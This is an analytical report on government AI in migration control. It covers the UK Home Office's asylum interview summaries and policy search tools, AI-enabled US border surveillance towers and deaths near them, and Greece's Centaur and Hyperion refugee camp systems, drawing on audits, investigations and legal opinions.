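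### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested the tools in four of its decision-making units, two for each tool, between May and December 2024. In each unit, some caseworkers used the tool and others worked without it.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
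| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |

The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the time the comparison group spent reviewing a transcript, so that group took about 72 minutes per transcript and the group using the tool about 49. With policy search, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

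These savings are plausible but uncertain. The Home Office chose units that were available rather than typical ones, and caseworkers recorded their own times.

Technical specialists also read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. If most of the bad summaries came from long, complicated interviews, the pilot left out the cases where the tool would have saved the least time.

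Even after this check, 23% of the 26 survey respondents, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42% thought a summary contained the right amount of information, although 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly. For policy search, 79% of the 39 respondents were confident that the answers reflected the country notes, and 5%, or two people, were not. The evaluation gives no error rate for policy search, and users' confidence is a poor substitute for one.

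### What the pilots could not show

The Home Office had reviewers check the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. They found a similar proportion of sound decisions in each and did not blame the tool for any of the faulty ones. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed, and a modest decline in quality could easily go undetected in a small sample.

The more basic problem is that specialists had already removed the summaries they judged bad, so the comparison shows almost nothing about what happens when a caseworker relies on a wrong summary. The evaluation also doesn't report appeals or how error rates differed by the applicant's language.

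The Home Office compared outcomes by nationality. For the summaries, it found no significant difference between the two groups for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test other characteristics properly. For policy search, outcomes were similar across nationalities and types of claim. These results are mildly reassuring about bias, but similar refusal rates do not show that caseworkers refused the right people.

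None of the caseworkers interviewed for the evaluation thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since people affected by automation bias usually don't notice it.

The evaluation acknowledges these limits. It recommends fixing the known problems before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely at first, and evaluating them fully afterwards. It also says the Home Office needed a larger sample to judge whether the tools were worth the money.

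### Errors in live use

Caseworkers now receive summaries that no specialist has checked. The Home Office has specialists examine a sample instead. From April to July 2026, they examined 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Specialists reviewed 56 a second time, and 30 failed again. If only these 30 count as failures, the failure rate is 15%.

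Open Rights Group calls this significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the two figures come from different tests. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the marking rules that the Home Office disclosed in September. A summary fails if specialists do not find it useful for getting to know the case, or if they give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this does not make it fail.

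In the pilot, by contrast, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Omissions may therefore count less in the live test, although a specialist could still call a summary with a large gap useless. In Mariam's case, the merged arrests would probably count against the summary, but the missing explanation might not.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is an estimate based on about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 summaries is large enough to give a rough overall error rate, whatever the total, but too small to show whether summaries of Pashto interviews, for example, fail more often than others. Checking a sample also cannot protect applicants whose summaries are not checked.

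Policy search now gets even less checking. In April a minister said specialists were still testing it, but by August the minister's successor had confirmed that testing had stopped. The country notes change as conditions change, so good results in 2025 would not guarantee good answers now.

### The minister's account of the safeguards

The Home Office gave conflicting information about when the summaries came into use. In *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer of 20 April 2026, it said that it had not yet rolled them out. On 28 April, Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, told parliament that they had become operational the day before (*Asylum*, Norris 2026). In another answer published on 28 April, he said that they were not yet operational (also titled *Asylum*, Norris 2026). Officials probably drafted the two answers at different times.

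Norris described the summary as an aid that cannot decide a claim. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox.

The inbox received seven reports about summaries in four months, according to Illingworth. Caseworkers probably came across more than seven bad summaries, given how many failed in a sample of 203. They may have missed the others or lacked the time to report them.

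Routine quality checks cover about 2% of decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the system was struggling before the summaries went live. The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to meet its quality standard, but inspectors calculated that 54% did in the year to October 2025. The department's own figure was 62%. About 84% of caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey said senior managers put quantity first. Staff who left typically did so after about 11 months, so many caseworkers have little experience to help them notice errors in a summary or a country answer.

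Tuckett's evidence on the tools themselves is mixed. The inspectors found that policy search varied in effectiveness and reliability. In their mid-2025 survey, 52% of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion said the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15% said they were not. Of the 137 who gave an opinion on productivity, 40% said the tools had made them more productive and 28% said they had not. The questions covered any AI tool, not just policy search, but the answers are less enthusiastic than you would expect from a saving of 37 minutes per case.

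Inspectors also found that some staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. This is a reasonable argument for having official tools, because if the Home Office withdrew them, some caseworkers under pressure might turn to software it had not tested and could not monitor.

It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. The time saved in the pilot has therefore not yet appeared in the overall results, but these figures don't show that the tools caused the slowdown, because the number of staff and the mix of cases may also have changed.

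### Can a caseworker save time and still read everything?

The Home Office says that caseworkers save 23 minutes when reviewing a transcript and that they still read all of it, two claims that are hard to reconcile. In the legal opinion, the barristers argue that checking a summary properly against the whole transcript would use up most of the time saved. They suspect that caseworkers will rely on the summary instead, at least when they are busy.

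The pilot does not prove that this happened. Caseworkers with a summary still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, enough to read 50 pages at about a page a minute. Knowing the outline of the story from a summary may also help someone read faster, but a reader who expects one three-week detention in March may skim past the answer about June.

The Home Office could investigate this by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long. It could also insert mistakes into summaries of closed or invented cases, give the summaries to some caseworkers, and count how many mistakes they catch. This would test human review directly without putting any applicant at risk.

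As a simpler alternative, the barristers suggest software that indexes the transcript. It might list answers 31, 58 and 83 as concerning Mariam's arrests. An index could miss an answer too, but the caseworker would at least read Mariam's own words.

### The legal opinion

The three barristers signed their opinion in February 2026, and Open Rights Group published it in March. They see no problem with Home Office caseworkers using AI summaries in asylum cases, as long as the caseworkers also properly consider all the original material. The barristers object to the lack of safeguards to make sure this happens.

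The first objection is that the Home Office may have failed in its duty to inquire. English law requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts, and courts demand more when a mistake could expose someone to torture. The barristers think the Home Office needed to assess the errors of both tools, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the merits of alternatives. The pilots covered some of this, but the Home Office rolled out the summaries knowing it had too little data to test fully for bias.

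Individual decisions could also be unlawful. A caseworker must consider all relevant evidence, and a summary that leaves out an important fact may prevent this. A court could overturn a decision based on a material factual mistake, such as the wrong date of an arrest. An applicant would still have to show that the summary misled the caseworker, which is difficult if they have never seen it.

Fairness is the most persuasive ground. The barristers argue that applicants have a right to know about the tools and to see the text they produce. Showing applicants their interview summaries would take little effort and reveal no secrets, because they already know what they said. They are also the most likely to notice a wrong date, and Mariam could have corrected hers before anyone made a decision.

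Data protection law supports the same conclusion, because it requires accurate and transparent use of personal data and gives people rights to see their data and have errors corrected. An exemption applies where these rights would harm immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it could cover the summaries. The exemption would be easier to defend for details of a fraud investigation, for example, than for an applicant's own account.

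The equality duty requires a public body to consider how a policy affects different groups. The Home Office says its completed equality assessments show compliance, but the barristers say they cannot be satisfied of this without a published assessment. In another ministerial answer, *Asylum*, Tapp (2026) said in April 2026 that the Home Office intended to publish updated assessments once the summaries were in use. It had not decided whether to publish its data protection impact assessments. Open Rights Group says that by October it had released those only in redacted form.

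### The government's reply

The Home Office says that humans make the decisions and the tools only help them. In reply to a freedom of information request, it said it would not tell applicants about the summary, because it is an extra aid and does not replace the transcript. Norris added that the department gives applicants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

That reply is somewhat persuasive for a search tool, since people don't expect to be told which search engine an official used. It is less persuasive for a tool that writes a new account of the applicant's own evidence. If interpreters or clerks had written the summaries and one in seven were unfit for use, applicants would have good reason to want to read theirs.

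The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, the model's instructions for summarising an interview, because of concerns about security and abuse. The barristers find this refusal hard to understand. An applicant could in theory phrase answers to influence the software, but disclosure could also reveal a basic flaw in the prompt, such as a missing instruction to include every date. The Home Office could show the prompt to an independent auditor without publishing it, but it has no plans to do so.

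Under the government's AI Playbook, issued in February 2025, departments should be open about such tools and list them in a public register. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook and said that the pilots came first. That explains why it did not follow the Playbook for the pilots, but not for the national rollouts. By late October 2026 neither tool was in the register, although the department's software for sorting visit visa applications was. The Home Office says it is completing records retrospectively.

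### Regulators and courts

Outsiders have had limited success in getting more information. On 8 June 2026, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, allowed the Home Office to withhold material about the pilot evaluations (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). It accepted that some of the material concerned the making of government policy and that some had come to the department in confidence. It did not rule on whether the tools handle personal data lawfully.

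The regulator is now investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspector has not confirmed that the tools will be inspected. An inspection could be especially useful because inspectors, unlike campaigners, can compare summaries with full case files.

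Bot Mutiny also relays a case from July 2026 in which a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. It is not known whether either official tool was involved, and the mistake could equally have come from the kind of improper ChatGPT use that Tuckett found.

The barristers expect judicial reviews about AI in government decisions. A challenge to these tools could follow the 2020 lawsuit over visa streaming, in which the Home Office backed down before a hearing. But claimants in that case could point to a rating that applied to whole nationalities. The asylum tools may make a different mistake in each file, and applicants do not know that a summary exists unless someone tells them.

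The software may also change before any court examines it. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If the Home Office moves the tools to a newer model, they may make fewer mistakes, but the error rates measured so far would no longer apply.

### Estimating age from a face

The Home Office also wants AI to help decide whether asylum seekers who say they are children are under 18. According to the legal opinion, a minister announced in July 2025 that software would estimate their ages, subject to further testing, partly because this was "the most cost-effective option". Such software compares a photograph with patterns learned from faces of known age.

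The current method of assessing age is a low standard to beat. Immigration officers at Dover make the first decision on a person's age based only on appearance and demeanour, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The borders inspector found weak training, rushed procedures and poor communication. A mistake can lead to a child being housed with adults, or an adult with children.

Software could estimate age more consistently than tired officers, but disputed cases tend to involve people close to 18, where even a small error matters. If its estimates were right on average but had a standard deviation of three years around the true age, it would judge about 37% of people who had just turned 17 to be adults, and the same share of people who had just turned 19 to be children.

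The Home Office could reduce the harm to children by treating someone as an adult only if the estimate was at least 23. Under the same assumptions, the software would misclassify only about 2% of the 17-year-olds as adults. But this threshold would leave about 84% of people who had just turned 20 for an officer to assess, so the software would settle few of the difficult cases.

No accuracy results from the Home Office's own tests appear to be public. In October 2026 Open Rights Group listed age assessment among the department's uses of AI, according to Bot Mutiny, but it is unclear whether this was a trial or regular use. A useful test would need photographs, taken in similar conditions, of people from asylum seekers' home countries who have reliable birth records. Exhaustion and weeks of travel can make a teenager look older, and software trained on ordinary portraits may not allow for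 that.

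## Surveillance towers on the US border

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has about 800 surveillance towers along the country's borders to detect people who have not yet had contact with any official. On a growing number of these towers, software determines whether a moving shape is a person before any agent sees it.

If a tower identifies a cow as a person, a patrol that goes to check will soon discover the mistake. But no patrol goes out when a tower misses someone, so that mistake stays hidden unless the person is found later, sometimes dead. In September 2026, two news organisations published the first large attempt to count deaths near the towers.

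### How an autonomous tower works

EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is an American digital rights group that maps the towers and quotes CBP's account of how they work. Its post *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* adds details from one of the agency's privacy documents. The process has five steps:

1. Radar scans the area and detects movement.
2. The tower turns a camera towards the movement.
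3. Software analyses the images and labels the object a human, an animal or a vehicle.
4. The system sends agents an alert with pictures and the location.
5. An agent decides whether the alert is real and whether anyone should go.

"Autonomous" refers to the first four steps, when nobody has to watch a screen or steer a camera. This is the appeal for CBP, which wrote in 2022 that it expected such systems to need fewer staff to monitor them, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*.

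In the fifth step, an agent reviews the alerts but can correct only false alarms, such as an alert for a person when the picture shows a cow. If the software labels a person as a cow, the agent may not get an alert.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Radar detects movement | A ridge is in the way, or the person has stopped moving |
| Camera turns | The camera is broken, or brush hides the person |
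| Software classifies | It takes a person for an animal |
| Alert goes out | The data link is down |
| Agent decides | Nobody is free to go, or the patrol arrives too late |

If each of the five steps worked nine times out of ten, and the failures were unrelated, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Broken equipment is a known problem, at least on older towers. About 150 of the 500 cameras in one tower system were out of order, according to an internal memo that NBC News reported on in October 2024. The magazine Reason pointed out that the Border Patrol, the part of CBP that uses the cameras, did not control the repairs. The Federal Aviation Administration handled the repair contracts.

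The software's classifications depend on the examples it was trained on. A vice-president at General Dynamics' technology division, GDIT, told Defense One that its supplier had trained models on what agents had seen at the border over the past 10 to 20 years. The categories included a cow, a person, a person with a rifle, and a person with a backpack "full of potential contraband". Local examples should help the software distinguish people from cattle, but camera images don't show what is inside a backpack, and people crossing a desert need a way to carry water.

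### Older towers and earlier virtual walls

CBP's towers come from three main makers. Anduril, founded by the inventor of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, makes the Sentry, which CBP calls an Autonomous Surveillance Tower. It runs on solar power, and a crew can put it up in hours without drilling or concrete, according to Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023). *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), a magazine history of the "smart wall", describes the Sentry as essentially a camera on a pole. Anduril's main selling point is the software.

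Elbit's Integrated Fixed Towers and General Dynamics' Remote Video Surveillance System were designed for operators watching screens. The General Dynamics towers mostly stand along the border fence and carry daylight and infrared cameras with a laser illuminator. The differences between the makers' towers are shrinking because CBP is fitting older towers with new radars, cameras and autonomous functions.

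The US government has been trying to build a "virtual wall" since 1997. The most ambitious attempt was a 700-mile "virtual fence" planned under President George W. Bush. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano cancelled it in 2011 because of problems with the technology and its deployment. Axios puts its cost at $1 billion. In 2006, Texas tried a cheaper approach, spending $5 million on cameras that streamed to the web so that volunteers could watch the border from home. The audience dwindled because miles of empty desert are dull to watch, which is a fair argument for using software instead.

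### 803 towers now and 2,300 planned

The best public figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the number of towers in the field as 803 on one page and 830 on the next. The correct number is probably 803, because the plan is to add 1,497 new towers and reach about 2,300 by March 2034, and 803 plus 1,497 is 2,300.

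Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026) describes the expansion as tripling the number of towers along the Mexican border. But officials told GAO that the 1,497 new towers were for coastal and maritime areas. Many people who will live near them may therefore be far from Mexico.

CBP expects about $1 billion for the towers from the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025. That is unlikely to pay for the whole plan. In December 2025 the agency ordered more than 200 extended-range towers from Anduril for $363 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. At that price, at most $1.8 million each, $1 billion would buy about 550 towers and leave nothing for upgrading the old ones, and 1,497 towers would cost about $2.7 billion. The coastal towers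 may be cheaper, but GAO reports that CBP needs more money than it has planned to operate and maintain what it deploys.

CBP merged four older tower programmes into one in 2022 and has run it ever since without an approved baseline, the document that fixes a project's cost, schedule and performance goals so that auditors can tell when it departs from them. Officials blamed changing budgets and orders to buy particular towers. GAO notes that department policy did not yet require a baseline, although the programme has 800 towers in the field.

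Officials have suggested a simpler baseline that would set the final number of towers and the completion date but omit the affordability analysis. This would make approval easier but give Congress less information. In October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dissolved its central office for overseeing major purchases, although it had restored at least one part of the office by May 2026.

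GAO lists three performance measures for the towers: detection, availability (whether a tower is working when agents need it) and data transmission. The existing towers, including Anduril's, have met all three. This is evidence in their favour, but GAO gives no error rates, and none of the measures covers what happens after an alert, such as whether agents respond. Testing for future deployments had not begun when GAO examined the programme.

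### A law that requires AI

Section 90004 of the 2025 law also bars CBP from spending this money on towers along the Mexican or Canadian border unless the agency has tested and accepted them as autonomous. The law defines an autonomous tower as one designed to use AI or other algorithms to detect, identify, classify and track objects in real time, and to adjust its operation without continuous human control. The definition includes the word "accurately" but sets no maximum error rate, so CBP decides what counts as accurate enough.

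Congress might simply have wanted to stop CBP from buying towers that require agents to watch screens. The condition also helped Anduril, whose towers were already autonomous. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2026) reports that Anduril at first won most of the money. CBP has deployed more than 350 of Anduril's standard towers, and the company had delivered over 40 extended-range towers when it announced the December order.

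Anduril's competitors are now trying to catch up. General Dynamics, Elbit and Advanced Technology Systems share a 14-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion. In March 2026 Defense One reported that DHS planned to add AI to 148 existing towers that year and to buy 50 next-generation ones. General Dynamics has designed a solar-powered tower that recognises objects on site, so it can send alerts by satellite instead of streaming full video. CBP does not seem to have published its acceptance tests, and it is unclear which competitors have passed.

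Estimates of the law's total surveillance spending vary because they cover different things. The Union-Tribune reports that the law directed $6 billion towards AI towers, but that fund also covers other border technology. Defense One gives a figure of $2.7 billion for surveillance upgrades on land and at sea. The towers are also part of what the government calls a "smart wall" of steel fencing, sensors and cameras. In *Trump administration’s $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border*, Santana (2026) describes the wall as going up rapidly.

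### More than 1,050 deaths within range

On the morning of 8 April 2024, José Morales Bernal, 31, walked into southern New Mexico within range of three newly installed Anduril surveillance towers. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, write that this should have set off a chain of alerts and human responses, but workers at a landfill noticed him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a news summary of the article.

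A 15-month investigation by MIT Technology Review and the Times of San Diego opens with his case. The journalists compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers. Between 2015 and early 2026, more than 1,050 people, roughly a quarter of the cases, died within the advertised range of a tower. More than 110 of them died within range of an Anduril tower, all since 2021.

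The smaller number does not mean that Anduril's towers work better, because they have been in place for less time and there were fewer of them at first. They may also stand where fewer people cross, or have a shorter range, either of which would put fewer deaths inside their circles.

Journalists who mapped migrant deaths near the towers put much of their work into finding records of those deaths. Texas has no statewide online record, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), a summary of the methods. The journalists asked sheriffs in 17 counties for their files and got usable ones from 14. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300, and some had lost records. For other states, the team relied mainly on databases kept by two aid groups, Humane Borders and No More Deaths.

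No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Map and Database* (2025) lists between 20% and 40% more deaths than the official count from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), depending on the area.

Current and former Border Patrol agents told the journalists that some algorithms had labelled groups of people as cattle, that some towers had failed to record crossings at all, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. The agents know the system, although those who want more colleagues have a reason to stress the staff shortage. Their accounts do not show how often each failure happens. Software errors and a staff shortage would need quite different remedies, and more towers would make the shortage worse.

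### Range, line of sight and dates

Advertised range is a distance, so on a map it draws a circle around each tower, as if the land were flat. A camera also needs a clear line of sight. Take a camera 10 metres above level ground and a walker 1.7 metres tall who is 1,600 metres (about a mile) away. If *h* is the height of the camera, *t* the height of the person and *d* the distance between them, the line of sight at distance *x* from the tower is at this height:

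*h* − (*h* − *t*) × *x* / *d*

At 1,500 metres from the tower, the line of sight to the walker's head is only about 2.2 metres above the ground, so a slightly higher bank would hide them. If the walker collapses and lies 30 centimetres high, a bush less than a metre tall is enough. Radar that detects movement may not help either, because the person is no longer moving. A tower is therefore most likely to help save someone if it detects them while they are still walking, before anyone could tell they were in danger.

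*She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) tells the story of Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed the border east of San Diego on 14 September 2025. She sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked. That afternoon she sent a last message saying that she could not go on. Her remains were collected about two weeks later, a mile from a General Dynamics tower and 1.4 miles from a newer Anduril tower on the other side of a hill.

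The journalists did test for such obstacles. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that people found at least 138 sets of remains within range of a tower in this part of California in the past four years. A terrain analysis suggested that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of these places. Across the whole border, most of the deaths were also outside the towers' blind spots. This answers the simplest objection to the count, though a terrain model may leave out vegetation.

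The dates of the towers and the deaths are harder to establish. CBP publishes no full map of its towers, so the team spent months looking through satellite images to find when each one appeared. A Pima County medical examiner helped them estimate when people had died from descriptions of the remains. If someone died in March and the tower went up in May, a small error in either estimate could lead the team to count the death as happening after the tower was built.

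The count could also be too low. The team's starting map had about 600 towers, while the government has about 800, so the count misses deaths near the others. The count also leaves out people who walked past a tower unnoticed and died beyond its range.

Even a perfect count of deaths near the towers would not give their failure rate. CBP puts towers where people cross, so more people will die near them than in places where nobody walks. Maps of remains also leave out people whom agents found alive because of an alert. Ten deaths within range of a tower would mean a high failure rate if 20 people had passed it, but a low one if 10,000 had. Nobody outside CBP knows how many people pass, and CBP may not know either.

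### The replies, and the missing footage

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean that the tower missed a detection. Both points are correct. A tower might have detected Morales Bernal and sent an alert that no agent followed up, in which case the software worked. CBP spokesperson Hilton Beckham said that the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals, and that the agency evaluates them on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. Neither Anduril nor CBP explained in its reply what happened in the individual cases.

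Only CBP could find out whether a tower sent an alert around the time of a death, because it holds the alert records and does not disclose which alerts came in then. It normally deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), and no rule requires a review when a person dies near a tower. Many bodies lie undiscovered for weeks or months, by which time the footage has been deleted. An investigator who acted as soon as Gómez Hernández's remains were collected would have had about two weeks before the footage was deleted.

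The journalists recommend that CBP check every death against its list of towers and find out why nobody spotted the person sooner. That seems a modest request, since the agency has the towers' exact locations and installation dates, which outsiders had to estimate. Saving footage from nearby towers whenever someone finds remains or reports a person missing would require little more than storage space.

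CBP could also measure detection directly by having staff walk known routes, day and night, and counting how many of the walkers the towers report. If it published the results, a company could no longer answer questions about missed people by pointing out that nobody can prove a miss.

### Arrests and rescues

Proponents say the towers help agents arrest more people who cross illegally and reach those in trouble sooner. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has little data to support either claim. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that CBP's records of when technology had led to an arrest were inaccurate and unreliable. Agents told journalists that keeping such records is still a low priority. Summing up several studies, Defense One concludes that towers alone do not increase the rate of arrests.

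Agents interviewed for Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* found it hard to link the technology directly to arrests. They valued it for "situational awareness" in places where migrants outnumber them. An agent who knows whether three people or 30 are ahead can prepare properly, but this benefit does not show up in arrest figures.

John Mennell, a spokesman for the agency in Arizona, told Context that surveillance helps agents locate people in trouble, and that agents answer more than a dozen calls for help a day. Surveillance probably helps with some of these rescues, but a rescue that begins with a phone call doesn't show that a tower would have detected the person without the call. Gómez Hernández was also in touch by phone, with her family.

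The towers' role in rescues would be easier to judge if CBP recorded how it first learned of each person agents found in distress, whether from a tower, a phone call, a relative or a passing patrol. Supporters of the towers could use these figures too, because they currently cannot count the lives the towers save.

### Do towers push people onto deadlier routes?

Critics also argue that the towers' deterrent effect causes deaths, because people who know where the cameras are may take longer routes through rougher country to avoid them. The Intercept (2023) reported estimates that at least 10,000 people had died crossing the border over about 25 years, and that most researchers believed the true number was considerably higher.

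Much of the research on the towers comes from Sam Chambers of the University of Arizona and the geographer Geoffrey Boyce. The two researchers combine records from the Pima County medical examiner with information from aid groups that leave water in the desert, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. One of Chambers's maps shows estimates of how much crossing each metre of ground raises a young man's body temperature. The researchers can use such a model to compare the effort of walking a direct route with the effort of staying out of view. Chambers told Reason magazine that his work shows towers forcing people into remote terrain, where they face "excessive physical exertion" and longer exposure.

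Defense One describes two further studies with similar findings. In 2020 the research organisation RAND found that towers in some places made arrests harder because people took detours to avoid the towers. A 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* found that people who walked around the watched areas lost twice as much water. Losing more water raises the risk of death in a desert, but this finding does not measure how many people died as a result.

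This research and the count of deaths near towers can both be correct. About three-quarters of the remains in the investigation were outside the range of any tower on its map, which is where they would be expected if people successfully avoided the cameras. Some migrants may know where the towers are and walk around them, while others, including those whose guides have abandoned them, walk straight past.

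The evidence for displacement is fairly strong in southern Arizona, where the researchers have the best data and people have few easy ways through. The number of deaths the towers caused is harder to estimate because fences, patrols, heat and smugglers' decisions changed during the same years. A stronger test would compare changes in where people died after each tower went up with changes over the same period in similar places without towers. The installation dates that the journalists worked out from satellite images would make such a study easier.

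Older towers left gaps that people could walk through. Defense One notes that neither the RAND study nor the one in *Political Geography* covers AI towers that might leave no gaps. More complete coverage could reduce the deaths, provided agents responded to the alerts, or it could push people to even more remote places. Because so many towers are planned for the coast, smugglers might also take boats further out to sea or land them further north.

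### Neighbours of a tower

CBP wants to put an Anduril tower in San Clemente, a beach town in Orange County, California. The site is 75 miles from the Mexican border and 1.5 miles inland. Residents and Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group, held a public meeting about it in April. EFF urged the town to reject the tower because this coast is busy with people who have nothing to do with immigration. Boats carry migrants up the Californian coast, so CBP has a reason to watch the water. But CBP could presumably also point the camera at gardens in the part of town between the tower and the sea.

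Other places have been more willing to accept towers. Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security* describes Presidio, where the proposed site was a wetland and bird sanctuary less than a mile from the Rio Grande. Anduril promised that the tower would take up a 16-by-16-foot area and need no digging. Presidio's residents already live beside an official border crossing, so they may see a tower as a smaller change than San Clemente's residents do.

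CBP can argue that autonomy protects privacy, because no operator has to watch a screen all day and the software only distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. An agent who gets an alert about a boat does have less opportunity to watch sunbathers than one who controls a camera by hand. But each alert about a person includes pictures, and on a crowded beach almost every moving object is a person. To be useful there, the system would have to filter out most of the people it detected, so the rules on where the camera may point and what CBP may store matter more than the classification.

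EFF (2026) argues that the towers are part of a network, along with drones, tethered balloons, ground sensors and number-plate readers, that threatens everyone who lives or works near the border. EFF had mapped 585 towers by January 2026, using public records, satellite images and road trips. Unlike the cameras in Greek refugee camps, which cover people inside a fence, the American towers monitor public land, ranches and beaches, where most people don't know they are on camera.

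### Why it is hard to sue over a tower

No court appears to have ruled on whether CBP can lawfully watch people with autonomous towers. The US constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. But in *Oliver v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in open fields, even on their own land, a rule that covers most of the area the towers monitor.

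Homes have much stronger protection. The Court treated a thermal scan of a house as a search in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required police to get a warrant for long records of a phone's movements. A resident of San Clemente could try to build on these rulings if a tower regularly filmed their house. They would also have to show that the surveillance affected them personally. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court turned away people who feared that the government was intercepting their communications but could not prove it. Proof may be hard for the resident to get too, because they can see the tower but only CBP knows where its camera has pointed.

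A person arrested after a tower alert can easily show that the tower affected them, but has little to gain from suing. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that immigration judges can usually consider evidence that agents obtained unlawfully. The person may also be out of the country within days.

The families of the dead have the most serious complaint, but perhaps the weakest legal position. They can sue the federal government for negligence, but the law exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, which could include where to put towers and which alerts to answer first. They would also need to prove that a working tower detected their relative, or should have, and that agents could have arrived in time. The footage that might prove this is usually deleted within 30 days. Quick deletion protects the privacy of people in San Clemente but makes it harder for families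 to learn how someone died, so a sensible rule would treat footage that may help explain a death differently from footage of residents.

Freedom-of-information requests are not an easy way to find out what the surveillance towers record. The artist D.A. Gonzales photographs the towers, then files requests to find out what they captured of him. In *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, Rosenthal (2026) describes the resulting "Self-Portrait" as a record of the limits of transparency.

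## Camera and entry-control systems in Greek refugee camps

Greece's migration ministry runs two surveillance systems in the EU-funded reception camps where asylum seekers live. Centaur combines cameras, drones and software meant to flag unusual movement, while Hyperion controls who enters and leaves. In April 2024 Greece's data protection regulator fined the ministry €175,000 over the two systems, without having to show that they had harmed anyone.

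### How the two systems work

Centaur's cameras cover the fence, the common areas and the corridors, but not bedrooms, toilets or showers, according to the Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum's *Centaur & Hyperion Systems in the Reception and Identification Centres* (2024), an assessment of the risks to people's rights. The video goes to a control room in each camp and to an incident centre at the ministry in Athens. The ministry keeps footage for 15 days, or longer after an incident. Each camp also has a drone. The ministry told the regulator that drones would fly only in emergencies, such as a fire or riot that guards could not reach, but its assessment also lists fence inspections as a use.

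Hyperion controls entry at the gate, where people pass through a turnstile using a card and a fingerprint. It also records the food and clothing each resident receives and any transfers between camps, so a mistake could affect more than entry. If the reader fails to recognise a resident's fingerprint, it makes the same kind of error, a false negative, that locked people out of the CBP One app. The ministry does not seem to have published an error rate for the readers.

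### What the ministry built and what it only announced

The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Απόφαση 13/2024* (2024), which imposed the fine, includes much of what the ministry told the Authority. The table combines information from this decision and the ministry's assessment.

| Part | What is known |
|---|---|
| Centaur's cameras | In pilot use on Samos, Kos and Leros and at Fylakio, near the Turkish land border, by March 2023 |
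| Incident centre in Athens | Main equipment in place by March 2023 |
| Hyperion's gates | In use; the regulator considered both systems fully operational by spring 2023 |
| Software to blur bystanders in copies of footage | Described by the ministry as a safeguard, but did not exist in October 2022 |
| Alarms for "illegal behaviour" | Still on the ministry's list in January 2024, but never explained |

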